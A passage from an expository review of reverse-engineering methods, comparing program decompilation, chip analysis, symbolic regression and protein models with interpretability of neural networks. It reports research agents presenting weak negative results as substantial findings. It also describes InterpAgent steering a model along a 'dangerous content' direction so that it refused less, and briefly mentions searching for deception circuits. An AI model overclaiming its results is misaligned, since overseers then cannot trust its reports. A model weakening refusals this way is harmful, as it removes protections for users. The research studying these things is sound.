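Three of them don't include the distance. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar examples, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

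The formulas aren't good evidence of the network's method, because PySR can return something strange for any set of poor predictions. But the failure also appeared in a separate test that didn't depend on PySR. The researchers trained copies of the network on 100 small sets of examples, each based on a different simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different physical states, and different answers for systems in similar states.

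The mass of a planet much lighter than its star has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so the network couldn't have inferred that mass from the positions. The control received the masses, which made its task easier. The two known forces from each test system reduce this problem, because they fix the product of the masses. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the recovered formula was still wrong.

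Vafa and colleagues think the network uses separate rules of thumb for different cases. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. A network's reconstruction of the board could have pieces wrong and still allow exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The network had kept enough information for its training task but not the whole board.

Some of the criticism concerns how widely the result applies. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling such a specialised network a "foundation model", a term usually reserved for large models with many uses. The researchers also gave three general language models from 2025 a small set of forces, without telling them what the numbers were. These models mostly did badly too, but they were tested on only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

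### Kepler instead of Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to the rounding. The network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each of the 7,000 values, so it has to learn which values are close together. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

They trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They also varied how many earlier positions a network could see. Newton's law needs only two, because for a short time step $\Delta t$,

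$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)+\mathbf a(t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf r$ is the position and $\mathbf a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The table shows how accurately a simple formula could read the force, or the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, from the networks' activations. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
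| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. It also predicts more accurately than the network that computes forces. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may still have a model of the world, since several models can fit the same data. More varied tasks could help distinguish these models.

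This is a good reply to the claim that the original network learned nothing general. But the new networks had an easier task because the central mass never changed, as in the table of Kepler's six planets, so they didn't have to learn how the force depends on it. The researchers also had to know which quantities to look for, and a quantity that can be read from a network may play no part in its predictions.

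*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives a reason to take this last problem seriously. The researchers trained orbit-predicting networks to report physical quantities as well. Learning to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the forecasts. But reporting physical quantities more accurately didn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable. In related networks that predicted the motion of pendulums from images, the researchers computed the forecast from learned equations of motion, and the average error for a simple pendulum fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

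Networks sometimes learn a textbook method. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on oscillators that computes the matrix exponential, a standard tool for solving oscillator problems. The evidence includes experiments that changed the network's internal values, so it is stronger than evidence from reading those values alone.

### Looking inside protein models

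Jumper and colleagues also studied how AlphaFold's predictions develop inside the network. They trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks to show what shape the network would predict if it stopped there. AlphaFold runs through the blocks four times, so this produced 192 intermediate structures per protein. The right shape for one bacterial protein appeared within the first few layers, but for a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the parts until nearly the end.

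These sequences show the steps of AlphaFold's computation, although they look like films of a protein folding. A real chain doesn't start with all its residues at one point or break apart as it folds. The intermediate structures are therefore evidence about AlphaFold, and only an experiment on the protein could show whether it folds in a similar order.

Other researchers, Elana Simon and James Zou, looked for features in ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing residues in protein sequences. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In some layers, more than 2,000 features matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Far fewer individual neurons did. Some features also marked sites that a protein database had not labeled.

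The evidence for these matches comes mostly from existing databases, so it is strongest for features that biologists already know about. To confirm a new one, a laboratory would have to change the residues that the feature marks and measure the effect on the protein.

### A discovery without a known function

AI agents now also look for new biology directly. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced one such result on 23 September. The company's biologists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

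The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that became the basis of a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. But nobody yet knows what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but noted that they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening. CRISPR also began as an unexplained repeat, so the finding may become important.

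There is also a dispute over who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research describes essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively in that research, and the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its work with the model. If any of that material influenced Claude, the announcement would be much weaker evidence that agents can make discoveries by themselves. The pattern could still be real, and other scientists can check for it in the DNA.

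### Research that no blind trial can score

CASP can rank protein predictions because every target has a measured structure, but an open research question has no known answer to grade against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to approximate a blind trial with two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent each paper's research question but not its findings. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's results as if reviewing them for a conference.

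The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious goals, and they finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

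Criticism from other AI systems didn't fix this. Dozens of rounds of automated review never led to an acceptance, and the reviews raised many of the problems the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first setup was probably not the main cause.

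Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. In CASP, a correct structure gets a high score no matter how the team found it, but a good answer to a research question may look different from the one the graders had in mind.

Blind peer review would avoid some of these biases, but it is much less consistent than CASP. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many generated papers and publicise only those that reviewers accept. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and logs so that other experts can judge the work, but for one of the two projects they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the original paper isn't public yet.

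## Where neural networks differ from programs and from natural systems

The methods described so far work on things people designed, such as programs and chips, or on natural systems, such as proteins and planetary orbits. A trained neural network falls between the two, because people design the training but not the resulting weights.

### Olah's comparison, line by line

In his 2022 note, Olah matched the parts of a network with the parts of a compiled program:

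| Program | Network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

He takes this seriously because reverse engineers understand programs that accept far more inputs than anyone could try. They can do so because the code compactly describes what the program does on all of those inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behavior.

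The weights also resemble a binary in that neither a weight nor an instruction means much by itself. A reader can't interpret `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` are, or a weight of 0.3 without knowing what the numbers it connects stand for. But a compiler derived the binary from source code by fixed rules, so volunteers could confirm their reconstruction of a game's source code by compiling it and comparing the bytes. Training starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce errors, so a trained network has no source code to recover, and no compiler would turn a correct explanation back into the same weights.

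Size is another difference. Olah points out that people have eventually understood programs as large as operating systems. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, about 50,000 times as much as the main program of *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, which took volunteers six years to decompile. File size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because much of a language model may be stored facts, which could be easier to explain per byte than a game's code.

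The comparison between architecture and processor holds up better. Researchers know exactly which operations a network performs and in what order. These operations reveal less than a processor's instructions do, however. A block of floating-point multiplication in an image viewer is probably the decompressor, but a transformer does mostly multiplication and addition whatever its task. A program also runs only part of its code on any one input, so an analyst can see which branches it took. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights take part in processing every token. (Some designs choose between blocks of weights for each token, which gives a little of this information back.)

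Activations hold intermediate results, as a program's memory does, but these results are often approximate. In the leap-year program, the variable `a` is either true or false. The small transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers never computes a true-or-false comparison between two numbers. It gives larger numbers more attention, and its output is nearly always the largest.

Larger models seem to work like this too. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules. One neuron might raise the scores of answers in a certain range, while another raises the scores of answers that leave a certain remainder. No single rule gives the sum, but the right answer usually gets the highest combined score. This makes it hard to know when an explanation is finished. If an experimenter disables one rule, the others may still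 produce the right answer, and finding half the rules doesn't reveal half the steps of an algorithm.

Olah considers the last line of the table the most important. A program's memory is easy to divide into variables because processors work on whole bytes, and most bytes hold one thing. He thinks understanding a network depends more on finding its equivalent of variables than on finding modules. In his view, a program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but one whose memory didn't divide into meaningful variables would be much harder. Networks also lack designed modules, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that their functions don't correspond neatly to architectural parts such as layers and attention heads.

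### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they don't match a program's variables well, even though they are the obvious candidate. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list.

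With three equally important features and two numbers to store them in, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Each feature gets a direction, at 120 degrees to the other two:

$$A=(1,\ 0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\ 0.866),\qquad C=(-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

To store the features that are present, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading for B is

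$$1\times(-0.5)+0\times0.866=-0.5,$$

although B is absent. This unwanted reading is called *interference*, and every pair of features here interferes by −0.5. The network then turns negative readings into zero.

| Features present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
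| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out, giving the same result as if none were present. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only 0.7 per cent of cases.

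In the study, a network that had to store five features in two numbers kept only the two most important when the features were common. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Large layers have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

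Networks can also calculate with overlapping features. Computing the absolute value of one number normally takes two neurons, so 40 neurons would be enough for 20 numbers. A network with 40 neurons and 100 inputs, most of them usually zero, learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 inputs by sharing neurons among them.

Elhage and colleagues invented the features in these experiments, so they knew which features a correct explanation should identify. They think it is very unclear how much of the detail, such as the triangles and pentagons, applies to real networks.

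### No disassembler for activations

A decompiler first divides a binary into instructions. Good tools do this almost perfectly on ordinary programs, because the processor's manual lists every valid instruction. The corresponding step for a network is to divide its activations into features, but there is no reference list of valid features.

Superposition makes the individual numbers ambiguous. If the first stored number in the triangle is −0.5, either B or C could be present. Researchers have to look for directions instead, but there are infinitely many, including mixtures of features. Someone who finds a direction for "cat or car" may not be able to tell whether the network uses it as a single feature or they have merged two features by mistake.

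In some parts of a network, even the axes are arbitrary. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, are an example. Rotating all of these lists and reversing the rotation in the weights applied to them changes the numbers but not the network's output, so there is no reason to expect any single position in the list to have a meaning.

Nobody knows how many features a trained language model has, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method has found. This matters most for exhaustive analysis. Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of features would be a large step towards showing that a network contains no circuit of a certain kind, such as one for deliberate deception. If the list is incomplete, a harmful circuit could depend on a missing feature. Targeted searches can also go wrong, since activations can resemble earlier examples of deception merely because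 unrelated features overlap.

### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Interpretability researchers have better access to neural networks than neuroscientists have to brains, and Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, then return to exactly the same neurons the next day. The model file contains the strength of every connection, whereas a map of a brain's connections usually doesn't include connection strengths.

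Researchers have removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and made a game-playing network unable to detect one kind of enemy while it kept its other skills. Nick Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of an image-recognition network from scratch and inserted it into the original. Rebuilding part of a network is a much stricter test of an explanation than describing which images activate a neuron.

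Researchers can also use *gradients*, which show how much a chosen number, such as one neuron's activation, would change if each input changed slightly. A researcher can start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it along the gradient until it strongly activates the neuron. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might be detecting ears, fur or something in the background. The generated image can help distinguish these possibilities because it contains mostly what the neuron responds to.

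Researchers can also retrain a network to make it easier to read, as Cranmer and his colleagues did with their particle network. Biologists cannot do the equivalent, which would be to regrow an animal with a simpler nervous system but the same behaviour.

Some of the advantages Olah listed are smaller for large language models. InceptionV1, the network he knew best, uses the same weights at every position in an image, so its early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for people to study them all. The first visual area of the human brain has roughly 150 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons in the layers that process each token separately. Researchers at different institutions could also work on the same copy of InceptionV1, and they knew some of its neurons by number. Companies keep the weights of most leading language models private,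 so only their own staff can do this with those models.

Companies that develop language models replace them within months, so an explanation of a model may be out of date before anyone has finished checking it. By contrast, a protein measured in 1990 still has the same shape, and the instruction set of an old games console will never change. Some findings about neural networks carry over from one network to another. For example, curve detectors appear in many vision networks. But researchers have to check this separately for each kind of feature.

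The lack of solved cases is a more serious disadvantage. AlphaFold learned from a large archive of measured protein structures, but no such archive exists for the mechanisms of trained networks. Tracr can produce networks that implement known programs, but these networks are much tidier than trained ones.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much perfect access would help without the right methods. They used the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had used photographs of the silicon to recover a complete netlist with 3,510 switching transistors. A simulator built from it runs old games and records the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and studied them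 with standard methods from neuroscience.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage, and checked whether each video game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
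| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly off.) Calling any of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be misleading, because they belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that only one game happened to need in order to start.

Next, Jonas and Kording compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel. The activity of a few transistors was strongly related to brightness, like that of some neurons in the visual system, but the five they examined had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

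Average activity in different regions of the chip rose and fell in rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were side effects of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A final analysis reduced all the activity to six patterns and compared them with 25 known signals. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

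These findings are real, but they don't describe the design that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from registers to an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording already had a perfect reconstruction of the chip in the simulator. Gurushankar and Grover would not count a stored simulation as reverse engineering, because they require an explanation to be much more compact than the system.

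The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a chip and the brain "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He noted that brains evolved, that their circuits can take over from each other, and that their responses vary. These differences should mostly make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they are a weak defence of the methods. His stronger objection is that a chip's hardware is separate from its software. Damaging transistors therefore could not locate *Donkey Kong*, which is in the game cartridge. A trained network, like a brain, stores what it has learned in its own connections, so experiments on its parts have a better chance of finding something specific to a task.

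The study also left out some methods, as the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab acknowledged in its announcement. Disabling one part at a time is a weak test of a system with backups, because if either of two parts can do a job, removing either one alone has no effect and both look unnecessary. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* adds that damage at one site can disturb distant parts that have no direct connection to it.

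*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the criticism to current interpretability methods, including *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. It describes these methods as mapping correlations in systems nobody has specified. This is unfair to patching, which changes the computation and can refute a specific claim. But disabling transistors also changed the computation, and it explained very little because the researchers had no specific claim to test.

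Jonas and Kording say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained any. Chip analysts do roughly this when they guess that a group of gates is an adder and use a solver to check. Jonas and Kording also think their experiments would have been more informative if they had controlled which operation the chip was performing. Interpretability researchers can choose inputs that isolate one operation, but they often have no guess about what to look for. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends borrowing algorithms from engineering and looking for them inside networks, but acknowledges that most complex tasks have no obvious candidate.

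### Complete wiring diagrams of worms and flies

Biologists have complete or nearly complete wiring diagrams for a few animals. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The diagram, together with experiments that destroyed individual neurons, helped biologists work out how the worm backs away from a touch. But it hasn't allowed anyone to predict the worm's behaviour in general.

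One reason is that the diagram leaves out some of the ways neurons affect each other. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues reported stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and recording which others responded. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because a neuron can also release molecules that act on cells it isn't directly connected to.

The wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024, covers about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons take part in feeding, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions they tested. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues simulated part of the fly's visual system. The diagram didn't give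 the connections' strengths, so they trained the simulated network to detect motion. Its activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Wiring diagrams have been very useful for predicting which neurons matter for a known behaviour, but much less useful for discovering what the rest of the brain does. The diagrams' lack of connection strengths can't be the whole reason, because researchers have all the strengths in an artificial network and still can't explain most of it.

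### Biology or code?

Two years before his comparison with binaries, Olah and several colleagues proposed treating interpretability as a natural science. Dynamically Typed's *Distill* summarises their argument. The field had no agreed way to judge its results, and other researchers wanted to adopt benchmarks from machine learning or user studies from software design. Olah's group preferred to follow biology and chemistry, where people examine an unfamiliar object closely and test specific claims about it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, makes a similar case, arguing that training resembles evolution, a simple process that produces intricate organisms.

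*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also expects neuroscience to supply more methods for studying networks. The Transmitter's *Trading places* observes that many neuroscientists now rank models by how well they predict brain activity, a habit they took from machine learning, while some machine-learning researchers have started looking for mechanisms.

The microprocessor study gives a reason to be careful about borrowing methods, since the ones it borrowed failed on a system far simpler than a language model. They failed partly because the chip has a clean hierarchy of gates, adders and registers, which they weren't designed to find. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain has such a hierarchy. Nobody knows whether large networks have one either. If they don't, methods from chip analysis will have little to find, and explaining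 one behaviour at a time, as biologists do, may be the best approach available.

The comparison with biology gives a more realistic idea of how much of a network anyone will explain. Biologists understand many mechanisms in detail but have no complete account of any animal, and no one expects one soon. The comparison with code is more useful for deciding how strictly to check each claim. Because researchers have full access to a network, they have little excuse for accepting the loose correlations that biologists often have to work with.

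The table compares networks with the earlier cases.

| Object and method | Is the right answer known? | Checker | Access | Coverage reached | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, matching decompilation | The bytes are, the source usually isn't | Byte comparison | Whole binary | All the code of several games | Reconstruction |
| Software, flaw finding | Only for planted flaws | Running the input that triggers the flaw | Source code or binary | Most planted flaws, an unknown share of others | Prediction about single inputs |
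| Chips, netlist analysis | To the designer | Solver, datasheet or original plans | Every gate, after photography | Registers and standard parts, rarely a chip's whole purpose | Reconstruction and partial mechanistic account |
| Programs, synthesis | The behaviour is | Tests or solver | Often only inputs and outputs | All of some short programs, most of the tested behaviour of some long ones | Reconstruction |
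| Measurements, symbolic regression | Only in tests | Fit to new data | Inputs and results | Laws with few operations | Prediction, sometimes a mechanistic account |
| Mathematics and software, formal proof | The statement is, the proof isn't | Proof kernel | Full definitions | Every case of the statement | Certification |
| Proteins, AlphaFold | For many measured structures | Laboratory measurement | Sequences and known structures | Confident shapes for 58% of residues in human proteins | Prediction |
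| Worm and fly brains, wiring diagrams | No | Experiments on animals | Connections, mostly without strengths | Nearly all the wiring, a few behaviours | Partial mechanistic account |
| Trained neural networks, interpretability | Only for networks built from known programs | Interventions, proofs for tiny networks | Every weight and activation, for those with the files | Whole algorithms in some tiny networks, selected behaviours in large ones | Partial mechanistic account |

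## How far automated explanation of neural networks has got

Human researchers did most of the interpretability work in the last row of that table. Language models now do some interpretability work, usually by writing short descriptions of single neurons or features, which researchers test against the network's activations.

### Describe, predict and score

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion weights. The procedure had three steps:

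1. GPT-4 saw pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. Using only this description, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activations on other texts.
3. A program calculated how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and no relation scores 0.

Suppose a neuron responds to amounts of money, and GPT-4 has proposed two descriptions of it:

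| Token | She | paid | 40 | dollars | in | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "numbers" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "amounts of money" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first description scores 0.37 and the second 0.99.

A little over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Superposition is probably part of the reason for this low share, so later work has mostly described features found by sparse autoencoders instead.

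A description with a perfect score predicts when a neuron is active, but it doesn't explain how the network computes that activation or how later layers use it. Even a complete set of such descriptions would therefore not be a mechanistic account of the network.

### Agents that run their own experiments

A description based on a fixed set of examples may fit them by accident, so some systems also design experiments. FIND, a 2023 benchmark, gave language-model agents functions whose correct descriptions were known. The agents could often work out a function's general behaviour but missed details that affected only some inputs. MAIA, a 2024 system, studied neurons in vision networks by generating and editing images to see what changed their activation.

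*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a more recent system, InterpAgent, which was tested mainly on Google's small Gemma 2 models. One part of it searches for features that are more active on one group of prompts, such as Spanish texts, than on others. Another part tries to explain a feature by writing 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, running them, and revising the description where the results contradict it. The system then ranks the descriptions using seven measures, some based on the activations and others on a language model's opinion of how well the description fits.

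In one case, the first description of a feature covered only knowledge and technical troubleshooting. The revised versions added that the text had to be in informal French.

The table shows how often one of the revised descriptions ranked above the original.

| Model writing the descriptions | Features tested | A revised description ranked best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
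| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These figures are weak evidence that the experiments helped, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present them as a consistent improvement. Each original competed with up to four revisions. With four revisions, all as good as the original, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. Two of the results are close to that figure and the third is well below it. The agent had also used the same seven measures to decide what to revise, which should have favoured the revisions. Comparing only the original with the final description would be a fairer test.

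InterpAgent got better evidence by intervening on a model with about 2 billion weights. It found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent dangerous content. Pushing the activations the opposite way made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request, while it still refused an unrelated illicit one and answered harmless questions normally. This shows that the direction affects refusals, although the demonstration used only a few prompts.

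### Agents that already knew the answer

Researchers can also test an agent on a circuit that people have already explained. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this with six published circuits, in models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the key to" with the right name.

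The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could look at which words an attention head read from, or replace a component's output with its output on a different prompt. It made about 14 such requests per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 compared the explanations with the published ones.

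The agent's results seemed competitive with the human explanations, but the researchers found several reasons to doubt what this meant:

- A version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single pass did about as well, so the agent's freedom to design experiments made no clear difference to the score.
- Claude had memorised at least one circuit. Without running any experiments, it could list the components of the circuit for the name task and their published roles. For another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.
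- Some of the published explanations were doubtful. One paper had described an attention head as reading from the previous token, but that token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of 150 texts.

Claude used the experimental results as well as any memory of the answer. Its accuracy on the name task fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70 per cent of the results with shuffled ones. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still find the pattern in the remaining results.

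They propose a checker that doesn't need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The checker swaps the weights that determine where each head looks, then separately swaps those that determine what it copies. The average change in the output is the distance between the heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to heads in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The grouping's score is the average of

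$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which is close to 1 for well-separated groups and negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Naming an object's colour, GPT-2 Medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

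The agent's groups are better than random ones, but in the first and third circuits they are much worse than the published ones. Claude can't improve its score by remembering a paper's terminology, because the swaps test the model itself. But the checker tests only the grouping, not the descriptions, so an agent that put the right heads together and gave them the wrong function would get the same score.

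### Explaining single weights

Most automated descriptions apply to neurons or features. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe individual weights instead. They used small transformers in which training had forced about 98 or 99 per cent of the weights to zero, and compared them with ordinary, *dense* networks.

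For each weight in their sample, they set it to zero and recorded where in a text the network's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to recognise those places. To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except at the places it picked out. If $L_0$ is the network's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{off}}$ is the error without the weight and $L_f$ is the error with the weight restored only at those places, then

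$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}.$$

For example, if removing a weight raises the error from 2.340 to 2.350 and restoring it at the chosen positions lowers the error to 2.341, recovery is 90 per cent. Restoring the weight at the chosen positions had to recover at least 75 per cent of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent. The explanation also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, since a function that picks out every position would explain nothing.

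One of the best explanations, that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code, recovered essentially the whole effect. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose explanation reliably passed when tested on new text.

| Network | Weights explained |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
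| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

(The abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse networks, which is more generous than this strict test.)

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zero weights as explained, which brings the total to the great majority of all weights, but zero weights have no effect on the network's behaviour. Of the nonzero weights, at least 85 per cent remain unexplained in every network. The method could miss some good explanations because its Python functions mostly test individual tokens and can't easily recognise, say, a reference to a person. A stronger language model also explained more weights. But even a successful explanation describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

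### Replacing a layer with its descriptions

If descriptions captured what part of a network does, someone could replace that part with the descriptions and get the same behaviour. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a language model with about 160 million weights.

Paulo and Belrose trained a *transcoder*, a second network that imitates a layer of Pythia using a much longer list of features. Their transcoder had 32,768 features, with only 32 active on any token. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. Another model, Llama 3 8B, then read each description and a piece of text and predicted how active the feature should be. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token.

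| Version of the layer | Pythia performed about as well as after |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with real activations | 25% of its training |
| Transcoder with activations predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of its training |

The second result was about as bad as deleting the transcoder's output. The descriptions therefore recovered almost none of the layer's contribution, although many sounded reasonable.

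The main problem was false positives. Even if the predictions for inactive features were right 99 per cent of the time, about 327 of the 32,736 inactive features would appear active on each token, ten times the number that really are. The actual accuracy was around 80 per cent, which gives more than 6,500 false positives per token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions to make most of them zero, but this also removed many correct ones. A description that is accurate by everyday standards can therefore still be far too vague to run a network.

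More detailed descriptions and a stronger model than Llama 3 8B would probably help. But the test takes a lot of computation. Covering one layer on 10,000 pieces of text took about 327 million separate predictions.

The first row of the table shows that the transcoder lost some of the layer's behaviour even before any description was involved. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder reproduces a layer's output from how well the whole model works with the transcoder in place. A small error in one layer may have a large effect later, so the whole model's performance is the better guide to what an explanation has missed.

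Researchers can also test such tools on a network with known parts. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the output of each layer of this kind is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. A transcoder found directions about 50 per cent closer to the true vectors than a sparse autoencoder did. This is a good reason to prefer transcoders for that network, but ordinary networks may store features differently.

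### Small circuits in sparse networks

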